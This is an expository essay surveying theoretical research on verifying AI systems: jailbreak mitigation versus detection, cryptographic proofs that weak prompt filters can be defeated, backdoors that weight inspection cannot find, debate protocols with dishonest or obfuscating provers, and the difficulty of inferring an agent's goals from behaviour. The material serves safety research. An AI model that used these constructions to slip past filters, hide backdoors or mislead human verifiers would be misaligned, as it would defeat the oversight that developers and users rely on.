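*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a setting in which the trainer is honest and the attacker controls only the inputs. The attacker sees the trained model and then submits one or more inputs, such as a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to make a language model ignore its restrictions. With *detection*, the verifier must flag the inputs whenever the model gets too many of them wrong. With *mitigation*, the verifier may also replace the model's answers with its own, and it must either return good answers or flag the inputs. In both cases the verifier must rarely flag ordinary inputs, and the attacker must be efficient.

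For classification, where every input has only one correct answer, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. A detector already serves as a mitigator, because the verifier can return the model's own answers along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the verifier flags any input on which the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. This catches every input that the model gets wrong and the mitigator gets right. If the model and the mitigator are each wrong on 1 percent of ordinary inputs, the verifier flags at most 2 percent of them by mistake.

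Gluch and Goldwasser don't claim this equivalence for dishonest trainers, but the comparison also works in the linear example. The model's answer for 5 is 90 and the corrected answer is 35, so the verifier learns that the model is wrong there. The verifier has recognised the trigger when it is used, although it might never have found it beforehand. It still can't tell whether someone planted the error or the error is accidental.

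When an input has many acceptable answers, the comparison fails because two good answers usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a generative task, where mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a model trained on K examples can answer inputs up to about level K. A valid answer to an input of level k is itself an input of level at least k + √k, rounded down. The attacker can start with an easy input and keep feeding the model's answers back to it. For K = 10,000, the input becomes too hard for the model after roughly 200 rounds.

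A mitigator can answer the hard input after drawing a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, far fewer than the model needed for training. A detector fails even with any polynomial number of examples. Half of the inputs in the task are encrypted, so the detector cannot tell an input that is too hard from an ordinary one. The encryption is *homomorphic*, meaning a model can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it and still produce valid answers.

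The proof that detection fails assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, in which a person's name or address can serve as their public key;
- publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge arguments that anyone can check without a conversation;
- strongly unforgeable signatures, for which an attacker cannot even produce a second signature on a message that already has one.

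This limit on detection is computational, since a verifier with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. The task is also artificial, so the result doesn't show that real jailbreaks are easier to mitigate than to detect.

### The premise that removal avoids

The impossibility argument first assumes that the verifier may have to judge either a safe system or an unsafe one. Removal avoids this premise because the customer uses only the output of the removal method, which is safe whichever of the two original models it starts from. The original models remain hard to tell apart, but a verifier can approve every output with no false alarms and only a negligible chance of approving an unsafe one.

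With global mitigation, the outputs are even statistically indistinguishable, since both are close to the same ideal distribution. Indistinguishability guarantees safety here because the verifier chose an ideal distribution it trusts, such as the distribution of models that honest training would produce.

These results don't cover neural networks in general because the method needs a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs. If the correct function is completely random, the answer to one input carries no information about any other, and querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. A 2009 theorem by Feldman, which Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite, implies that a removal method that works for every data distribution generally can't be much faster than learning from random examples.

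The task must have this structure, whatever the network's architecture. The methods cover a neural network that computes a nearly linear function if it is accurate enough. But for photographs, nobody knows a rule that derives the correct label of one picture from the labels of random others, and real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible images. In 2024, the researchers left open whether broader classes of functions that are common in real data have a suitable structure, and whether a verifier could do better by using the model's weights, which none of their methods examine.

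## Verifiers weaker than the system they check

Random queries can repair a model only if its task has a known structure. For general-purpose language models, developers often add a *filter* instead, a separate program that reads each prompt and blocks those likely to produce a harmful answer. A filter has to run fast and use little compute, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter works. But a weak verifier can do far more if it can question a stronger party, even an untrusted one.

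### Filters with less computing power than the model

The filter's designers may query the model while they build the filter, but the filter doesn't have the model's weights. The filter must let harmless prompts through with high probability, since otherwise it could block everything.

According to the main theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make that model produce harmful answers. No filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart, and the second source generates prompts about as fast as the first.

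The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. In a time-lock puzzle, the sender can lock a message quickly, but nobody else can open it without a set amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in 1996. It relies on squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder on division by N, a product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, people who don't have the primes must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help. The sender knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. For example, if N is 77, or 7 × 11, then squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1024. The sender can divide the exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep only the remainder, 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, also assumes that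 one-way functions exist.

The filter and the model both run in polynomial time, so the limit comes from a much smaller gap in computing power than the gap between efficient and unlimited verifiers. A filter can avoid the limit with only about as much computation as the model uses.

Ball and colleagues also prove two versions that hold against every polynomial-time filter. In one, the malicious user shares a secret key with the model, and the proof needs only one-way functions. In the other, the user needs only a public key that the filter may also know, and the proof assumes public-key encryption. Both versions require a model built to cooperate with attackers. The main theorem involves no shared key, so any user could misuse the model.

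All three theorems show that some model defeats the filter. Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in a contrived way, but argue that an outside body that can't see inside a model needs a filter that works for every model. A filter that can also rewrite prompts can fail too. If some watermarks survive a certain kind of edit, a filter limited to such edits does not prevent harmful answers from some models.

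### Giving the filter as much computation as the model

The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter that is allowed as much computing time as the model. If this filter can also query the model, it can get the answer and examine it before the user sees it. An *output filter* makes the same check with less computation, because the model has already produced the answer. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

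The second theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. It assumes that some measure rates the long-term harm of every answer, but that neither the model nor the filter can compute it. Then for every model M there is another model M′, about equally fast, and a harm measure that rates the answers of M′ as harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can tell these answers from M's, even one that runs longer than the model.

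This limit is still computational. If the harm measure rates M's answers as safe, anyone who could compute it could tell the two models apart perfectly. The harm measure is also tailored to the model, so the proof doesn't show that real harms are this hard to recognise.

Ball and colleagues also object that if a filter is as powerful as the model, developers need some way to make the filter safe, and they could then use the filter in place of the model. They conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. But a filter can have as much computing time as a model without having the model's abilities. A very simple program can square numbers for as long as a large model can, and the program itself poses no danger.

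A developer could also give the filter full computing power for only a random sample of prompts. Checking one prompt in 20 this way adds about 5 percent to the computation required. If the check always detects harm, a user who sends 100 harmful prompts has a 0.6 percent chance of escaping detection. This would catch repeated misuse but miss most isolated harmful answers.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that auditors should have access to a model's weights. They prove that filters without the weights can fail, but not that having the weights would be enough. An auditor with the weights still could not detect the backdoors in the networks that Goldwasser and colleagues construct.

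### Checking a sum of 2^100 terms

A filter only reads what it receives, but in an *interactive proof*, a polynomial-time verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The graph protocol works this way too, but here nothing has to stay secret. In 1992, Shamir proved that interactive proofs can decide every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, and it needs no hardness assumption. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game with a polynomial number of moves.

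The main tool is the *sum-check protocol*. Let g(x, y) = 2x + xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 5. The claim is true, since the values are 0, 0, 2 and 3. All arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime larger than the sum.

1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but keeps x as a variable. It sends the result, 2x + 3x = 5x.
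2. The verifier checks that 5x gives a total of 5 for x = 0 and x = 1. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 40. Since 5 × 40 = 200, which is 99 modulo 101, the prover now has to show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 99.
3. The prover sends g(40, y), which is 80 + 40y.
4. The verifier checks that 80 + 120 = 200, which is again 99. It picks a random number for y, say 7, and works out that 80 + 40 × 7 = 360, or 57 modulo 101.
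5. The verifier computes g(40, 7) itself, gets 57 and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 5x, because that would fail the verifier's first check, so it has to send another line, such as 6x. Two different lines modulo a prime meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random x is that point with probability at most 1/101. If it is, the prover can answer truthfully from then on. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim. If x is 40, for example, it must show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 38, when the correct value is 99. It has to send a wrong line again, which gives it a second chance of at most 1/101 to avoid detection. If both chances fail, the verifier detects the false claim when it calculates g itself. A false claim therefore survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent.

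The verifier could have added up four terms itself. A sum over 100 variables has 2^100 terms, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. If no variable appears with a power above 3 and the prime is just above 2^100, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 300/2^100, or about 2 in 10^28.

Logical formulas can be turned into such sums. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x, so adding up a formula's values counts its solutions. A prover can therefore convince the verifier that a formula has no solutions. If a network is available as a circuit, and another circuit defines which outputs are forbidden, the prover could show that no input produces a forbidden output. Obfuscating the network wouldn't prevent this, since neither party has to understand how the network works.

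However, the prover may have to add up all the terms. *Doubly-efficient* interactive proofs avoid this for polynomial-time computations. The prover needs only polynomial time, and the verifier needs much less time than repeating the computation would take. These proofs can't shorten an exhaustive search through all of a network's inputs.

### When the answer depends on human judgement

The verifier could compute g(40, 7) in its last step, even though the original sum used only inputs of 0 and 1, because it had a formula for g. Many safety questions depend on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. A person can judge whether paragraph 0 or paragraph 1 of a two-paragraph contract is misleading, but can't judge paragraph 40 because it doesn't exist.

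Complexity theorists treat such judgements as answers from an *oracle*, which a computation can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not hold in general for computations with an oracle.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol handles all such computations efficiently. The difficulty arises when the result depends on every answer. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of 1,000 paragraphs are misleading, a prover can reverse the result by lying about one paragraph, and a verifier that checks 10 random paragraphs finds the lie only 1 percent of the time.

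Chen and colleagues give protocols for two easier cases. In one, the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. To change the result, a prover must then lie about more than a share ε of the answers, which spot checks can detect. If ε is 1 percent, 300 random checks have at most a 5 percent chance of missing every lie. In some of the protocols, the prover first sends checksums of its answers so that it can't choose them after learning which ones the verifier will check. In the other case, the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, as g was, and one query is enough.

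### Debate between two unlimited parties

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover that argues against the first. The verifier is a person, or a program that can consult one.

Suppose a proposer claims to know the result of a computation with about a million steps, some of which call for human judgement. The proposer states what the computation's memory contained at the halfway point. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and a critic picks a half to dispute. The proposer then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and the critic again picks a half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the verifier checks it with at most one human judgement. A computation with 2^100 steps would take 100 rounds.

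With a single prover, the verifier would have to guess which half was wrong, whereas the critic can identify it because it has run the computation itself. Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind, in which the honest side wins whatever the other side does, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, their result still holds when the computation queries an oracle.

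Both debaters have unlimited computing power in this result. The honest one needs it, since running a computation with 2^100 steps is infeasible. The result also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other. Chen and colleagues point out that debate between AI models requires both to have the same abilities and one of them to be truthful. Irving and colleagues noted that this depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell.

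### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a proposer who claims that a large number N is prime when it is the product of two secret primes.

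The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. The critic must pick the range where this is false. The proposer divides that range into ten again, and the debate continues until a single number is left. The critic can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The critic therefore knows that the argument contains an error but can't find it. If N has 600 digits, the search for the smaller factor takes about 300 rounds, and a critic that guesses in each round has about a 1 in 10^300 chance of success.

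A verifier could also run the Miller–Rabin test, so it wouldn't need a debate to settle this question. The problem is serious when only the debaters can tell that a claim is false. The verifier then sees a critic who can't point to an error, just as it would if the claim were true. The limit is computational, because a critic with unlimited computing power could factor N.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by making the proposer write out its whole argument. The critic names a step it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, the honest side needs time of order T log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

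People don't always give the same answer, so a second version uses probabilities. In one example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because its methods are flawed. The model must estimate how likely a person is to agree with the exclusion, say 75 percent. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. In this version, the honest side wins with probability at least 60 percent, and repeating the debate can raise this.

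The number of human judgements needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the result is to them. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the result shifts by at most Kδ. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million judgements of a single disputed step. A version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

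Doubly-efficient debate also requires a complete argument that people could in principle check step by step. It can't settle questions for which every such argument is exponentially long. The debaters must predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when those judgements are wrong.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the short arguments of the original proposal but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into q subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each combination of them is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and after d levels a human judges the last question. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of an error and loses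 them if it is wrong.

Suppose that a claim is true only if ten subclaims are all true, and that exactly one of them is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator can treat each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, which gives the original claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 90 percent. If the prover picks a subclaim and objects that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average gain of zero.

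In general, the estimator needs probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always produce probabilities that meet this requirement on average. Computational indistinguishability protects the honest side because the prover can't exploit errors it can't detect.

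The estimator could also give low probabilities to the subclaims of a true argument. An honest prover can overcome this only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do is 4-stable, because changing the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the positive studies. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has a ρ of q, so mathematical proofs with many steps are less stable. The protocol may reject a correct argument that isn't stable, but it doesn't reward a false one.

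The guarantees have other limits:

- They concern average points over many questions, so the verifier can still be wrong about a particular one.
- The estimator's extra computation includes a factor of q·2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 10 billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

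In July 2026, the researchers corrected the definition of stability after three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem.

The protocols differ in how much the two sides may compute:

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Unlimited | Unlimited | A false claim rarely survives, but the computation can't consult people |
| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | The honest side wins |
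| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial time | Unlimited | The honest side wins, or wins at least 60% of the time if human answers vary |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest prover | Enough to answer every subclaim | Unlimited | The prover earns a minimum average score if its argument is stable |
| Prover-estimator debate, honest estimator | Somewhat more than the prover | Limited | The prover scores well on average only if it usually answers correctly |

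### Short explanations of surprising facts

A helper could also give the verifier a single written explanation. In 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center used an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers to formulate a conjecture about when such explanations exist. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, Gowers would expect a reason, because so large a deviation would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence.

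The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to *reversible* circuits with 3n-bit inputs and outputs. A reversible circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A single counterexample disproves P, but the obvious way to confirm it is to try all 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros.

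If a circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each of these inputs would give an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n. The chance that none of them did would be

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about 10^−445. For large n, it is so small that we shouldn't expect even one circuit of polynomial size to have the property by chance. Yet some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

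The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that some efficient verifier, given a circuit and a piece of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every problem with short proofs of "yes" also has short proofs of "no". Most complexity theorists doubt this, as do the Center's researchers. They think that requiring only 99 percent of these circuits makes the task much easier, because the verifier only has to recognise some structure that might explain the property.

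As a result, acceptance doesn't prove that a circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. It has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent, and the verifier has to accept all such circuits that might have it. The second condition also covers only random circuits, so an attacker could design one that the verifier wrongly accepts. The conjecture would therefore not by itself give a regulator a safe test.

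It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the advice. If someone has obfuscated a simple circuit, the advice could be the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, which would let the verifier repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. Someone who has only the obfuscated circuit might never find this advice. A member of the Alignment Research Center gives a related reason for monitoring training: if the finished weights could be obfuscated, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

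The conjecture remains unproven. The researchers first proved a similar statement about graphs with surprisingly many triangles, but found that case too simple to be informative. They report in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* that small circuits with property P had obvious structure in their experiments, though large ones may not. They also say that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The researchers replied that the conjecture covers only facts too unlikely to occur by chance, and that an explanation need not be a proof.

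*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. According to the introduction to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Center hasn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time, although its confidence in its wider research depends partly on it. The broader principle is still part of the Center's plans. But a member of the Center writes that they don't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

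### What a helper cannot supply

Interactive proofs, debates and advice can help a verifier that has the relevant information but can't work out what it implies. Suppose a verifier sees an encrypted message and wants to know which of two long messages it contains. If the sender used a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed, a helper with unlimited computing power can find the seed and show it to the verifier, which can then quickly decrypt the message. A dishonest helper almost certainly can't find a seed that produces the other message, because there are far fewer seeds than possible messages of that length.

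With a one-time pad, a helper can also show a key that decrypts the string to the first message. But a second helper can show another key that decrypts it to the second, and both keys pass every check. If the helpers have seen only the encrypted string, they have the same evidence.

The same reasoning applies to any conversation between the verifier and its helpers. Suppose that what the helpers know about a safe system is within total variation distance ε of what they know about an unsafe one. They compute their messages from this knowledge, their coin tosses and the verifier's questions, so the conversation is a test of what they know, and its advantage can't exceed ε. In the example based on the work of Bogdanov and colleagues, a helper with only the network's weights could give the verifier an advantage of at most about 0.003, no matter how long the helper computed or what the verifier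 asked.

The trainer can offer more evidence because it knows how it chose the weights, and it can show this if the weights came from a random seed that it and the verifier agreed on.

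## Inferring goals from behaviour

Behaviour may not contain enough evidence to show what an agent wants, even for a verifier that knows what the agent would do in every possible situation and has unlimited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an AI system that learns people's preferences by watching them, but the argument applies equally to a person watching an AI system.

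### One policy, many goals

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. A *reward function* measures how much the agent values each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. A *planner* turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if p(R) = π.

A chess player who loses every game may want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well. In general, a planner p with reward function R behaves the same as the opposite planner −p with reward function −R, because −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Asking the player doesn't help, because his answer is also behaviour, and someone who was losing on purpose might say that he wanted to win.

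The first theorem has two premises.

Premise 1: The verifier's only evidence is the policy.

Premise 2: Any function from reward functions to policies could be the agent's planner.

Any reward function R is compatible with any policy π, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

Probabilities don't help us infer an agent's reward function from its policy unless some planners are more likely than others. Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or switches rooms. If it always does the same thing in the same room, it has four possible policies. If all planners are equally likely, each reward function leads to each policy with probability 1/4, so learning the policy doesn't change the probability of any reward function.

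In the distinguishing game, two pairs that fit the same policy give the verifier exactly the same view, so the total variation distance between the two views is zero. More tests would help a verifier that had missed a rare trigger, but they would not help this one because it has already observed all of the policy's behaviour.

An assistant that acts on a wrong guess can do a lot of harm. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals possible under R. That gap is the largest possible regret, and at least one of the two regrets must be half of it or more. So whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann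 take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Their second theorem relies on three further premises, each about short programs.

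Premise 1: A short program can compute the policy from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward function.

Premise 2: Short programs can build three "degenerate" pairs from the policy:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
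- the opposite of the second pair.

Premise 3: A short program can turn any pair into its opposite.

The first two premises imply that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The third implies that the right pair and its opposite are about equally simple. Choosing the simplest pair is therefore not a reliable way to infer whether the chess player wants to win or lose. Also favouring pairs that run faster doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that always outputs π takes about as long to run as π itself.

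Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but present this as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone may not determine which account is reasonable.

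These arguments show that the right pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain a planner and a reward function that most people would recognise as correct. If so, the right pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones. The result about opposite pairs is more secure because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Similarly, in physics, an empty initial state and a law that lists every later event would fit all observations. But physicists can predict those events without deciding how to divide the explanation between the law and the initial state. An assistant that tries to satisfy someone's preferences must separate the planner from the reward, because it is supposed to pursue the reward and correct for the planner's mistakes.

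Armstrong makes the same argument in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. In a note on that post, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning. He still thinks it suggests that those penalties would also fail.

### The choice of programming language

The first theorem doesn't involve simplicity, so it holds whatever language the programs are written in. The second depends on the language because the length of a program does. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if converting a pair to any of the three degenerate pairs, or to its opposite, never adds more than c bits to its shortest description. They don't give a value for c, and say only that it should seem intuitively low.

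The theorem is false in a language where the right pair has the one-character description "0" and every other pair needs an enormous program. But designing such a language would require already knowing the right pair.

Even a modest c allows a strong preference. A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. If c is 20, the language could make the right pair up to about a million times more or less likely than its opposite. Enough data would outweigh this preference if the two pairs predicted different behaviour, but they predict the same behaviour, so observing it never corrects the preference.

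### If the verifier knows the planner

Even a verifier that knows how an agent plans can't completely determine the agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what remains unknown for several kinds of planner.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms has a *discount factor* of 0.5, which means that a reward counts half as much for each step it has to wait. Rewards can now be any numbers, and the table shows three candidates:

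| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Go from B to A | 1 | −9 | −9 |

Under reward 1, the agent likes being in B. Under reward 2, it enjoys arriving in B, dislikes every further step there, and dislikes leaving even more, like an addict. Yet the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, because every plan that starts in A has the same value under both, and every plan that starts in B is worth exactly 10 less under reward 2. For example, if the agent starts in A, goes to B and stays there, reward 1 gives a total of 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and reward 2 gives 5 − 4 × (0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1.

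Reward 2 comes from reward 1 by *potential shaping*. This assigns a number Φ to each state, here 0 to A and 10 to B, and adds

0.5 × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. When the agent adds up its discounted rewards, the terms for later states cancel. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, and it is the same for every plan.

Perfect planners go to B and stay there under all three rewards. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent makes mistakes, but less often when they would lose it more reward. The probability that it takes an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the most reward it can expect after taking that action and β measures how consistently it chooses well. With β = 1, it leaves B 38 percent of the time under rewards 1 and 2, but only about once in 36,000 steps under reward 3. The mistakes show how much reward the agent loses by leaving B, which perfect behaviour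 doesn't reveal.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by changes that leave each action's average reward the same. More reward functions are indistinguishable when the planner is perfect, because any two with the same best actions produce the same behaviour.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

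Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the verifier wants to do with the reward function. Rewards 1 and 2 rank all policies in the same order, so an assistant can use either one to choose between policies. Reward 3 has the same best policy but ranks the others differently. If the agent starts in A, going back and forth between the rooms is better than staying in A under reward 1, but worse under reward 3. This difference is harmless if the assistant can carry out the best policy, but not if it has to choose between going back and forth and staying in A.

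The agent behaves the same way under both rewards, and this ambiguity can become harmful when conditions change. Suppose the assistant is more patient than the agent and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Under reward 1, it should still take the agent to B and keep it there. Under reward 2, staying in B forever now has a value of −40 and leaving at once has a value of −9, so the best policy is to stay out of B.

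If Φ(B) is 52 instead of 10, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to just 0.51 is enough to reverse the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any change of discount factor can make the inferred reward as wrong as their measure allows, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

The same can happen if the consequences of actions change. If the door between the rooms always worked while the verifier was watching, the verifier learned nothing about the reward for trying to leave A and failing. Once the door starts to jam, the average reward for trying to leave could be anything. This result assumes that the reward may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

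Watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new environments when the observed environments are sufficiently varied, even if the verifier never identifies the reward completely.

Another way is to restrict the possible rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a condition under which, if the reward depends only on the current state, behaviour determines it up to an added constant. The two rooms meet this condition, so assuming such a reward would rule out reward 2. But the same assumption would lead the verifier to misjudge a real addict.

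The verifier cannot learn how the agent plans from either method. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy can already specify what the agent does in every environment, and each opposite pair of planner and reward function still fits it.

### Assumptions about how agents plan

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a verifier needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as planning well. They argue that people must share such assumptions because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes.

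A prior belief about planners can make verdicts more accurate without making the views any easier to tell apart. If 99 percent of chess players who lose every game want to win, a verifier that always answers "wants to win" is right 99 percent of the time. Its advantage is still zero, and it is wrong about every player who loses on purpose. The 99 percent figure also can't be estimated from behaviour alone, because each player in the sample presents the same problem. Assumptions that work for people may also be wrong for an AI system.

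The assumptions don't always have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate show that a verifier that wrongly assumes Boltzmann-rational planning still infers a reward function with the correct optimal policies, provided the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. To infer the correct ranking of all policies, the verifier can be wrong only about the parameter β. A verifier that assumes perfect planning has no such tolerance for error.

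Many human mistakes are systematic, though. A method based on Boltzmann rationality will infer that a smoker who resolves every day to quit tomorrow prefers to go on smoking, and that the chess player wants to lose.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assumes an upper limit on each agent's regret, which is how far its behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. In the two-room example, suppose the agent starts in A, goes to B and stays there. If its goal were the negative of reward 1, its regret would be 1, so a limit of 0.5 would rule this goal out. But the limit would still allow 0.4 times the negative reward, which has a regret of 0.4, and a reward of zero for everything. A limit on regret is therefore informative only if the verifier also knows the scale of the rewards.

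### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy may compute it differently, so a verifier that can see the computation has more evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his is even stronger. She matches his bet, either because she wants to win his money or because she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

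Suppose Alice is a program that could be written in two ways. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if it is above 50 percent. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and bets if it is below 50 percent. Both make the same choice here, but the code is evidence of which goal she has. This inference works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and brains and trained networks don't come with such labels.

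Sometimes even knowing an agent's complete algorithm is not enough to determine its goal. Armstrong gives an example in which the algorithm is fully known and only a few lines long. The agent presses a button called B(0) until someone else presses X, and then presses B(1) until X is pressed again. The agent may want to press B(0), in which case pressing X forces it to act against its wishes. It may want to press B(1), in which case pressing X frees it to do so. Or pressing X may change what the agent wants.

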